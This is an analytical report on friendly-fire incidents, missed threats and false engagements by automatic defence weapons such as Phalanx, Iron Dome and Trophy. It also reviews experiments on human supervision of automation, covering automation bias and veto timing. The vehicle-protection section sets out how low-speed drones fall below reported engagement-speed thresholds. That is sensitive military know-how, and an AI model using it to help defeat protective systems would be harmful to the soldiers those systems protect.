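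According to a widely repeated account, the gun hit its target drone, then engaged it again as it fell towards the sea, with *Iwo Jima* in the line of fire. If that is correct, the error was in kill assessment. A large piece of drone still travelling towards the ship might not meet the software's criteria for a kill, so the gun would keep treating it as a threat. This explanation is technically plausible and implies that the gun was in automatic mode, but the account is weaker evidence than a published inquiry would be.

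Regardless of what the software did, people had arranged the exercise in a way that let a friendly ship end up behind the target. None of the three tests that Phalanx applies to a track covers what lies beyond it, so the gun can select a valid target and still kill someone with the rounds that miss.

The evidence about the mode is better in the case of USS *Jarrett*, the frigate whose Phalanx hit the battleship USS *Missouri* off Kuwait on 25 February 1991. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* states that the gun was in "the automatic engagement mode" when it fired a burst at chaff, the radar-reflecting material that *Missouri* had released as a decoy. *Jarrett* was two to three miles off the battleship's port side. *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four 20 mm rounds hit the ship. Most had lost so much energy that they only dented it and bounced off,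 but one went through thin metal and across a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

The Department of Defense mainly wanted to know whether the rounds had exposed sailors to depleted uranium, and its description of the damage relies on the executive officer's recollection. It may also have the timing wrong. It places the burst during an Iraqi missile attack in which the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down a Silkworm anti-ship missile, but The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two separate alarms that day.

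In The War Zone's account, the real attack came at about 4:52 in the morning, and *Jarrett*'s Phalanx did not fire because the missile was out of range. In the afternoon another British destroyer, HMS *Exeter*, saw smoke ashore and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. *Missouri* released chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and *Jarrett*'s gun locked on to it and fired. This version is more detailed and fits film shot aboard *Missouri*, so it is probably the better one. If it is correct, there was no missile that afternoon, and the sequence began when people misread the smoke.

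The Department of Defense wrote that the Phalanx "malfunctioned", without naming a part or a fault, while The War Zone mentions no malfunction. A cloud of chaff soon slows down and drifts, so it should fail the minimum-speed test unless the crew had set the limit very low. This makes a fault more likely. But a decoy canister moves fast just after launch and could have met the gun's targeting rules then.

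*Missouri*'s own four Phalanx guns did not fire during the morning attack, although the crew had switched them from standby to automatic engagement and released decoys. The decoys would have been moving away from *Missouri*'s guns, so they would have failed the guns' test for approaching objects. From *Jarrett*, the afternoon's chaff may have looked like an approaching object. Each gun applied its rules from its own position, and the ships apparently had no effective way to identify the object to *Jarrett*'s gun as a friendly decoy.

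### The aircraft that Yugiri shot down

On 4 June 1996, during the RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a US Navy A-6E Intruder, a carrier-based attack jet. The jet was towing a target for the destroyer to shoot at. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from *Yugiri* picked them up within minutes. One needed surgery for cuts to his face.

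Early explanations blamed a mechanical failure in the gun, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The Japanese inquiry instead found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the American aircraft to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake, as The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported.

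A person therefore ordered the shot, so the case belongs with those of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* rather than with *Jarrett*. It is uncertain how the gun came to aim at the jet instead of the target. An operator may have picked the wrong radar contact, or the gun may have selected the nearer object once the officer released it to fire. The published findings do not specify the gun's mode, and a premature order could lead to either error.

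The inquiry's finding makes much more sense if the tow cable was as long as American officials said. They put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was only 100 metres long. The jet was flying at 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second. With the longer cable, the target would have followed roughly 25 seconds behind, so if the order came half a minute too soon, only the jet would have been within range. With the shorter cable, the gap would have been about 0.6 seconds. No order could have been timed that finely, and the gun's radar would have had to distinguish two objects very close together.

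This part of the exercise measured how quickly *Yugiri* could respond to an air threat, which may have encouraged the officer to order fire early. Afterwards, Japan temporarily stopped using live ammunition in exercises. The War Zone notes that later versions of Phalanx have cameras aligned with the gun, so a crew can look at a target before firing. A camera would have helped aboard *Yugiri*, where the weather was clear and the aircraft was expected, but it would help much less against a missile that arrives within seconds.

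### The gun at Lohatla

The deadliest accident in this class happened on land on 12 October 2007, when a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla. The gun was a Mark V, another name for the widely used GDF-005. The accident is now a standard example in writing about killer robots.

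In early press coverage, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that fired hundreds of shells until it had emptied two 250-round magazines, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. A week after the accident, The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked in its subheading whether a software glitch was to blame.

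The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a very different account, reported in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). He said that eight guns had stood in a line 20 metres apart, that technicians had just finished repairing the one that malfunctioned, and that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. It was the soldiers' first day of the exercise with live ammunition.

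These accounts cannot both be right. The gun's two barrels together usually fire about 1,100 rounds a minute, so firing 500 rounds would take about 27 seconds, and an eighth of a second would allow only two or three. The Register combined the accounts, writing that the gun fired for an eighth of a second before it ran out of ammunition, which is impossible if the magazines were anywhere near full. But the two or three shells implied by the minister's figure seem very few for 24 casualties, even with explosive ammunition and crews standing close together. The exact length of the burst is therefore uncertain.

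The cause is better established. Police and forensic experts were already investigating when the army set up a board of inquiry, according to *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). In January 2008 the minister announced the board's findings, which the South African reporter Neo Semono summarised. On the gun involved, number 124, the connection had broken between a selector lever for the hand-operated drive and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. Engineers and scientists from outside the army also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country.

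ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the board and the police had ruled out negligence and a software fault. That conclusion followed an engineering investigation, whose methods Kirsten (2008) presented in *Accident investigation* at a conference held by South Africa's national research council. The official finding is much better evidence than the first week's speculation, although it came from the state whose army owned the gun.

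The public summary explains how the barrels could swing away from the firing line, but not what command the gun was executing when it fired. No account of the inquiry suggests that software selected the soldiers as targets. Lohatla is therefore evidence about the mechanical safety of powered guns, and about returning one to a firing line straight after repair. It should not count as a false engagement in automatic mode. It still raises a concern about human supervision, because if the minister's figure is even roughly right, the burst was over before anyone could have reacted.

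### Defences that were not ready

The deadliest missed threat at sea in this record was the attack on USS *Stark*. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq called the attack a mistake. The crew had known about the aircraft well before it fired and had tried to radio it, but they did not treat it as a threat because Iraqi aircraft often flew over the Gulf to attack shipping.

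The Navy's inquiry blamed *Stark*'s captain and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons for failing to prepare the defences. The ship's Phalanx gun stayed in standby. Switching it to automatic might not have been enough, because on a frigate of this class the gun sits at the stern and the superstructure blocks much of its view forward. The missiles came from roughly ahead, so the crew might also have needed to turn the ship to give the gun a clear arc of fire.

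Less than a year later, a Silkworm missile flew towards a convoy in the Gulf escorted by the destroyer USS *Chandler* and the frigate USS *Reuben James*. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship* reported that Phalanx was set to fire automatically if the missile approached. An officer named Smith told reporters of coming within about a minute of firing a longer-range missile at it. Neither ship fired. The case shows how a crew can make the firing decision themselves when they have a minute to think, and leave the gun to fire automatically when they don't.

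On 14 July 2006, during the war in Lebanon, an anti-ship missile fired by Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette INS *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four sailors. *Hanit* carried a Phalanx and interceptor missiles, but its crew, like *Stark*'s, had not set the defences to engage. The Israeli navy had not expected Hezbollah to have such a missile. Some press accounts also say the crew wanted to avoid firing on the many Israeli aircraft nearby. If so, they reduced the risk of a false engagement by accepting the risk of missing a real attack, which they considered remote based on their intelligence.

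The crews of *Stark* and *Hanit* could have used an automatic mode but either chose not to or never considered it. These cases are often cited in favour of automation, and they do support it on reaction time. They give weaker support for leaving the gun in automatic mode permanently, because it does not use IFF. *Stark* was among civilian and friendly traffic, and *Hanit* was apparently under a busy stream of friendly aircraft.

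### When the last layer worked

On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down a Houthi anti-ship missile in the Red Sea. *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, put the missile about a mile from the ship. Officials told CNN that American destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, but that *Gravely* had to use its Phalanx gun, the first time a ship had done so since those interceptions began.

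A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers eight miles in about 43 seconds and one mile in a little over 5. By the time it was a mile away, the crew had lost most of the time they could have used to judge the target. Phalanx normally opens fire at about 2 nautical miles, so a kill at about a mile is roughly what its designers would expect. It is more worrying that the missile got past the ship's outer defences, or that nobody detected it in time to use them.

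The evidence for this well-known case is thin. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that a US defence official declined to discuss how *Gravely* shot the missile down. Almost every account relies on the same unnamed officials who spoke to CNN. They did not confirm that the Phalanx was in automatic mode, although that is the natural assumption with about five seconds left. *Gravely* has only one Phalanx, mounted on the rear superstructure, so a missile from another direction might have been harder to stop.

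A more recent close call involved a ship's deck gun rather than Phalanx. In June 2025 the destroyer USS *Thomas Hudner* was helping to defend Israel when two attack drones approached, one close behind the other. According to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), a short-range missile hit the leading drone less than a mile from the ship. The crew saw the second drone only after that, when it was already too close for the ship's missiles. The combat management system selected the 5-inch gun, which hit the drone on its third shot, a few hundred feet from the ship.

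That wording could mean that the software selected the weapon and fired it, or that it recommended the gun and a sailor approved. Which of these happened matters more than the distance. Letting software choose a weapon for a target that people have already declared hostile delegates much less than letting it choose the target. The case is good evidence that a gun can engage targets inside a missile's minimum range, but weak evidence about automatic target selection.

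### Iron Dome's false alarm

On the evening of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries in southern Israel launched about 20 interceptors, and sirens sounded in nearby towns, although no rockets had been fired from Gaza. The Israeli military said that machine-gun fire during a Hamas exercise had triggered the launches and that the system had been too sensitive. Iron Dome can ignore rockets heading for open ground, but this ability did not prevent the false launches.

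The software probably misclassified bullets tracked by the radar as rockets, then correctly calculated that their path would end near an inhabited area, which made the threat look more real. The military's explanation does not establish whether operators approved the launches or failed to stop them, since Iron Dome can run in either mode.

The false alarm used up 20 interceptors, as many as one launcher holds. Had Hamas followed the gunfire with rockets, the defenders would have had fewer interceptors ready. Commanders could make the system less sensitive, but it might then miss rockets launched from very close to the border, whose short, faint tracks may at first resemble gunfire. When defending towns, it is reasonable to prefer an occasional wasted salvo to a missed rocket, provided no friendly aircraft are overhead.

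The Israeli military acknowledged that Iron Dome mistakenly shot down one of its drones during the fighting with Gaza in May 2021. Although the drone was uncrewed, this was the same type of error as firing on a friendly crewed aircraft. It is again unclear which mode the system was in.

### What falls to the ground

Most rounds that miss from a ship's gun fall into the sea, but land-based systems fire over the people they protect. The land version of Phalanx therefore uses explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air if they hit nothing, instead of the naval gun's solid rounds. Some danger remains because rounds can fail to self-destruct. A four-second burst at 4,500 rounds a minute is 300 rounds. If one in a hundred failed (an illustrative figure), each burst would drop three live rounds somewhere beyond the base.

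Debris from a successful interception can also kill. On 25 August 2024, during a large Hezbollah attack, an Israeli sailor was killed and two others were wounded aboard a patrol boat off northern Israel. The military initially found that an Iron Dome interceptor, or fragments of one, had hit the boat while engaging a drone. The system had selected a real threat, so a safety record limited to false engagements and missed threats would omit this death.

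Responsibility for damage on the ground is also easy to dispute, because interceptors and rockets fall in the same places. In July 2024, an explosion killed 12 children and teenagers on a football pitch in Majdal Shams, in the Golan Heights. Israel and the United States attributed it to a Hezbollah rocket, while Hezbollah denied responsibility and blamed an Iron Dome interceptor. The rocket explanation has stronger support, including rocket fragments that the Israeli military displayed, so Hezbollah's denial is not sufficient reason to count the deaths in Iron Dome's record.

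### Vehicle protection

An active protection system can injure nearby friendly troops even when it works correctly. The Russian Arena, for example, destroys an incoming rocket with a shower of fragments a few metres from the tank, and its designers advise keeping infantry at least 20 to 30 metres away. Soldiers in a town often want to be much closer to the tank for cover. The Israeli Trophy fires a narrower cluster of projectiles to reduce this danger, but the manufacturer's low estimates of the risk to nearby troops are not casualty statistics from combat.

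If friendly infantry come too close, the crew can either accept the danger to them or switch the system off. Switching it off puts the tank in the same position as *Hanit*, with a working defence that cannot engage. An army that recorded only injuries caused by the system would miss the tanks that rockets hit while it was off.

The software also has to avoid false activations by rejecting nearly all the bullets, stones, birds and fragments that surround a vehicle in battle. Arena reportedly engages only approaching objects that travel at between 70 and 700 metres per second, a range that covers most rockets and anti-tank missiles, and ignores small objects such as bullets. Phalanx uses similar rules.

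Cheap drones exploit the lower limit. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from a height *h* reaches the ground at a speed given by

speed = √(2 × 9.8 × *h*)

A grenade that a drone drops from 50 metres hits at about 31 metres per second, and one dropped from 100 metres hits at about 44. It would have to fall from 250 metres to reach 70. A small attack drone that flies into its target at 150 km per hour hits at 42 metres per second. Under Arena's reported criteria, all of these except the grenade dropped from 250 metres are too slow to engage.

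This weakness has appeared in combat. On 7 October 2023, Hamas released video of a drone dropping an explosive onto an Israeli Merkava tank, a type that carries Trophy. The video does not show whether Trophy was on, and the system's speed limits are secret, but it was originally designed to stop rockets and missiles arriving from the side. Rafael, the manufacturer, has since announced an upgrade against drones attacking from above. As with Phalanx, a lower speed limit could cause more false activations. Trophy's record in Gaza before 2023 is not enough to predict how the newer software will behave.

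### The cases compared

The table leaves out Majdal Shams because the evidence points to a rocket, and *Chandler* because nothing fired. "Unclear" means the public evidence does not establish the mode.

| System | Event | Mode | Type of error | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, USS *Stark* | Two missiles hit the ship, 1987; 37 killed | Standby | Missed threat | Crew did not treat the aircraft as hostile or prepare the defences | Official inquiry |
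| Phalanx, USS *El Paso* | Rounds hit USS *Iwo Jima*, 1989; one killed | Unclear, probably automatic | Stray fire | Reportedly engaged a falling target drone again | Official statement on the hit; cause unconfirmed |
| Phalanx, USS *Jarrett* | Rounds hit USS *Missouri*, 1991; none hurt | Automatic | False engagement | Fired at chaff; unspecified malfunction | Official account, with a dispute over timing |
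| Phalanx, *Yugiri* | Shot down a US A-6E, 1996; both crew survived | Unclear; a person ordered fire | False engagement | Order came too early | Official inquiry, through the press |
| Phalanx and missiles, INS *Hanit* | Missile hit the ship, 2006; four killed | Not set to engage | Missed threat | Navy did not expect the weapon | Official findings, through the press |
| Oerlikon 35 mm gun | Lohatla, 2007; nine killed | Unclear | Stray fire | Broken connection in the traverse mechanism | Official inquiry, summary only |
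| Iron Dome | About 20 interceptors launched, 2018 | Unclear | False engagement | Treated gunfire as rockets | Official statement |
| Iron Dome | Shot down an Israeli drone, 2021 | Unclear | False engagement | Not established | Official acknowledgement |
| Trophy | Drone bombed a tank, 2023 | Unclear | Missed threat | Attack from above | Attacker's video |
| Phalanx, USS *Gravely* | Shot down a missile at about a mile, 2024 | Unclear, probably automatic | None | – | Press, from unnamed officials |
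| Iron Dome | Interceptor hit a patrol boat, 2024; one killed | Unclear | Harm from a valid engagement | Interceptor or fragments | Initial official finding |
| 5-inch gun, USS *Thomas Hudner* | Shot down a drone at a few hundred feet, 2025 | Unclear | None | – | Press |

*Jarrett* is the only case in which officials confirmed that a false engagement happened in automatic mode, and it injured nobody. *El Paso* would add a death in automatic mode if the usual explanation is right. The small number of confirmed cases does not show that the error rate is low. For half the cases in the table, nobody outside the armed forces can tell whether a person approved the shot. A gun firing at a flock of birds over an empty sea is also less likely to become public than a missile hitting a frigate, because it leaves no wreckage and no reason for a press release.

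That difference in visibility is a reason for caution in comparing the table's death counts. The missed threats aboard *Stark* and *Hanit* killed 41 people, while stray fire killed ten, nine of them at Lohatla, and the false engagements killed nobody. Missed threats do seem to have been deadlier for ships, probably because anti-ship missiles carry large warheads and a ship can have hundreds of people aboard. But the *Yugiri* crew shot down an aircraft, and the two people in it survived largely by luck.

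The first explanations of both incidents were unreliable. Officials initially suspected the machine in the *Yugiri* case, but the inquiry blamed two officers. At Lohatla, the press suspected software, but the inquiry blamed a broken mechanical part. Anyone compiling records within a week of each incident would have classified both as computer errors.

The cases also come almost entirely from the United States, Israel and countries close to them, plus South Africa. The table includes no Russian or Chinese gun, which more likely reflects what those navies publish than how safely their guns operate. According to Watts and Bode, one radar can direct two of Russia's AK-630M guns at once. A single false track could therefore cause both to fire.

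Cases where an automatic gun correctly holds its fire also leave almost no record. *Missouri*'s four guns were in automatic mode during a real missile attack, with decoys in the air, and did not fire. *Chandler*'s convoy had a Phalanx set to automatic while a Silkworm flew towards it, and nothing happened. These facts are known only because a sailor filmed the battleship's plotting room and an officer spoke to a newspaper. There must be many more such hours, and records of them would show how often an automatic gun encounters something it should not fire at.

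## Experiments and field studies of human supervision

The supervisor of an automatic gun may have nothing to do for months while the gun correctly holds its fire. The case for supervision depends on that person still noticing when the gun selects the wrong target. Experiments suggest that people often miss a machine's errors, and sometimes give up a correct judgement because a machine's output contradicts it. But most participants were students or members of the public, and none was supervising a real weapon.

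### Watching for rare errors

Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for an infrequent signal, declines with time. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of professional air traffic controllers, cites an earlier finding that target detection fell by 15 per cent within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. Controllers are a reasonable stand-in for air defence crews because both watch radar tracks for hours. According to *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a 2026 review, controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours, and their attention fails both when traffic is light and when the workload suddenly rises. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a 2004 class presentation at MIT by Bertuccelli, draws the same comparison but notes that a Patriot crew cannot direct the traffic it watches. The crew waits for an event that requires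 a quick and precise response.

Unlike tired operators, who look for errors but miss them, complacent operators have stopped expecting any. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* links complacency to very reliable systems, which operators come to overestimate. Earlier work reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Both experts and novices were susceptible. Making a weapon's software more reliable could therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining errors.

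Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* explains that people who monitor a task instead of doing it become less able to detect a system's errors and to take over. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) adds that they may struggle to find the source of a fault and choose the right response. For example, an officer who looks up at an alarm has only the symbol on the screen to go on, while one who has followed the aircraft since take-off already has some idea of what it is.

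An aid may not prevent these problems. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment on detecting undersea threats, found that alert participants did no better with automatic cues than without them. With the cues, participants' detection did not get worse as they tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms, which would give a supervisor little reason to stop a mistaken shot.

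### Accepting the wrong answer

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

Most experiments on target identification test for errors of commission. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, students searched slides of army terrain for camouflaged soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had members of the public judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

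In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then tried to recall how one image had been marked, heard a humanoid robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to launch a missile.

| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy of the aid | Result |
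|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* | 91 college students, some without an aid | About 90%, 75% or 60% | Probability of relying on the aid too much 0.27, too little 0.13 |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Right or wrong at random | Changed their answer in 23% of rounds with advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, compared with 702 young people from the earlier survey | Right or wrong at random | Followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, against 9.0% for the public |
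| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people in the first of two experiments | Random | Reversed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed |

The robot's advice did the most damage. Participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but when the robot disagreed, the accuracy of their final answers fell to 53.8 per cent. If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, these figures imply that participants abandoned about 53 per cent of their correct answers and about 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to offset the effect of the bad advice. Uncertainty probably explains the result, since the people who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. Haste does not explain it, because participants had unlimited time for the first judgement.

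Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background knowledge of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. But changing an answer was not always an error, because the advice was often right. Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds. That is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice.

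The cadets were better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice compared with 52 per cent for the public. The headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate both groups' susceptibility to bad advice because they include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public when they looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

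Military training may explain this difference, but the study cannot establish that, because West Point selects its students and the two groups took the test at different times. The public took it in 2022, before AI chatbots became widespread, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the aid had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but an army's assurances could also lead its crews to trust a flawed system.

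Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, a tendency called algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals about equal the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include many people whose first answer was already right.

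Studies of face matching, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, provide better evidence of people overruling an accurate machine. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock with a simulated recognition system that was more than 90 per cent accurate. People did better with the system's help than alone, but worse than the system alone. They overturned some of its correct decisions and failed to correct some of its errors. A human check can therefore increase the total number of errors, although that may be acceptable if it prevents the most harmful ones.

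### How far the laboratory resembles a watch

These experiments differ from air defence in ways that could make real supervisors perform better or worse. In the aircraft and robot experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. A Patriot operator usually sees the machine's classification first and may never form an independent view. The experiments may therefore underestimate automation bias. They also provide little evidence about errors of omission, which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge their design could not test.

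The machines also failed far more often than a weapon in service should. An aid that is 90 per cent accurate over 226 slides makes about 23 errors. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, which simulated choosing targets from a command post, the aid gave 50 correct recommendations and then got 40 of the next 200 wrong. A participant soon learns to expect mistakes at that rate, but an air defence operator might go a whole career without seeing a false engagement. Raising the error rate gives researchers enough errors to count, but it also removes much of the complacency they want to study.

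Real errors also tend to cluster, as the false missile tracks did in Iraq in 2003. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reproduced some of this clustering with 98 undergraduates at a simulated submarine periscope. Their automated aid was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. A supervisor who knows such a pattern can learn when to distrust the machine, whereas an overall accuracy figure would be little help.

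Many participants had no relevant skill, and some of the tasks were unlike combat. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) had 36 university students sort ellipses and circles. Studies with military participants are more relevant but tend to be small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a study of whether infantrymen fire at friends or enemies under time pressure, had 12 soldiers. In 2026 USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, tested 17 active-duty aviators on a flight task with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Trained crews should recognise aircraft better than students do, but they also work longer shifts and fear for their lives.

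Good tests of a veto with a time limit are particularly hard to find. *Don't blame me* (2026) comes fairly close. Participants watched ten videos of drone flights, each with an alert telling them to take over. Ten seconds after the alert, the video stopped, and they had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. But the study was about how people judge moral responsibility, and in the last trial every action led to a crash. The pause also let participants consider a frozen situation, whereas a real missile keeps approaching while the operator decides.

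Bertuccelli estimated that a Patriot crew takes 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load the data. The middle step is the crew's main chance to object, and at its shortest it lasts about as long as participants had to identify an aircraft.

### Two services with similar automation

Outside the laboratory, the closest thing to a controlled comparison is between how the US Army runs Patriot and how the US Navy runs Aegis. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined both in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They found that the two systems have closely matching modes but that the services use them differently.

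| | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends, person fires | "Auto SM" setting | Semi-automatic mode |
| System fires unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" setting | Automatic mode |
| Doctrine | Favours decisions by people | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance |
| Staffing and training | Several qualified sailors help identify a track; manuals warn of equipment faults | Rote drills that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system |
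| Serious errors | *Vincennes*, 1988; *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army had built a bias towards the machine into its organisation, while the Navy had built in a bias towards human judgement. Their conclusion about the Army is well supported, since it agrees with the Defense Science Board's review and with Hawley's account of how crews were trained. They also say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved a wrongly identified track. If so, requiring human approval did not prevent those incidents, but the evidence on the F/A-18 incident points more towards an automatic launch.

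The comparison is weaker on the Navy. It quotes a 1991 training manual that warns sailors that IFF may be faulty and tells them to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But the manual adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors who follow that instruction rely on equipment they have been told may be faulty, in the case where a mistake is most likely. The crew of *Gettysburg*, which fired at two Navy jets a month after the comparison came out, also took the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a threat.

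Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified Iran Air 655 as a civilian aircraft and that the crew of *Vincennes* did not register this. The official inquiry does not support the first claim, because Aegis had the aircraft's altitude and speed right but not its type. The crew did not overrule a correct identification, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion.

The comparison shows that a mode switch alone does not determine how closely people supervise a weapon. Doctrine, staffing and training also matter, and a service can change them without changing the software. The comparison cannot show which approach is safer. Patriot crews in 2003 were mainly watching for ballistic missiles, while Aegis crews protect ships from aircraft and cruise missiles and have more people to do it. The Aegis errors killed far more people than Patriot's, but nearly all of them were aboard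 one airliner. There is also no count of the friendly aircraft each system tracked without incident. With only two organisations and a handful of accidents, many other differences could explain the results.

### How much depends on the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure a supervisor's influence. For a weapon that classifies objects and a person who decides whether to engage them, the formula is

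human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, engage or not, and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, it is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the machine's classification is known. The person's share is zero if the classification always predicts the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and 100 per cent if the classification is no help in predicting it.

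Suppose the machine calls half of all tracks targets, and the operator goes against it 10 per cent of the time, equally often in each direction. Half of all tracks are then engaged, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the machine's answer is known, the only uncertainty is whether this is one of the operator's departures, so H(Z | Y) is the entropy of a 10 per cent chance, or 0.47 bits. The operator's share is 47 per cent. The same calculation for other operators gives:

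| How often the operator departs from the machine | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of tracks | 8% |
| 10% of tracks | 47% |
| 50% of tracks | 100% |

The last row shows a limit of the measure. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent, because the formula measures influence, not skill. More importantly for supervision, if the machine was wrong on exactly 1 per cent of tracks and the operator corrected every error, the operator would score only 8 per cent despite having done the job perfectly. A low score therefore does not prove that a supervisor is useless.

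In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, the person and the machine look at different evidence, and 20 per cent of objects are real targets. When the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from similar objects, the person's responsibility falls below 20 per cent. When the two are equally good, it is between 40 and 60 per cent if both are accurate, and between 60 and 80 per cent if both are poor. They conclude that simply requiring a person in the loop can leave that person with the blame for an outcome they hardly influenced. They also assume an ideal operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and makes the best possible use of its advice, a standard the participants in the robot experiment fell far short of.

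The model can give the same score to a person in the loop and a person on the loop because it assumes that both have time to make the same choice. This assumption fails when a weapon has only seconds to act. If the operator runs out of time, the shot goes ahead in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model does not account for time and list this as future work.

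### What a veto achieves

Critics can fairly call a supervisor's veto nominal if the supervisor cannot react before the first shot. Defenders of supervision reply that the person can still stop the second. The CSET comparison confirms that both Patriot and Aegis let a person halt an automatic engagement. Without that control, a software fault could make a weapon fire at one friendly aircraft after another.

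How much this is worth depends on how quickly the weapon fires again:

shots fired before the stop = 1 + (time to stop / time between shots), with the fraction rounded down

Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds from the first launch to recognise a mistake and stop the weapon. The weapon will have launched one missile by then if it launches one a minute, but four if it launches one every six seconds.

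The best evidence for the reply comes from the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. According to Riggs, its officers held their fire when more false missiles appeared on the display the next day, because they no longer trusted it. An unsupervised weapon would not have become more cautious unless someone had programmed it to. However, the loss of the Tornado ten days before the F/A-18 was shot down did not prevent the second loss, and aboard *Gettysburg* nearly five minutes passed before anyone in charge ordered a halt.

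A supervisor also has to find out that the first shot was a mistake, which can be difficult because a friendly aircraft that has been shot down vanishes from the radar just as an enemy missile would. Bertuccelli listed a lack of immediate feedback among the problems of the Patriot operator's display. If nobody outside can reach the crew, they may mistake the first error for a success and become more ready to fire again.

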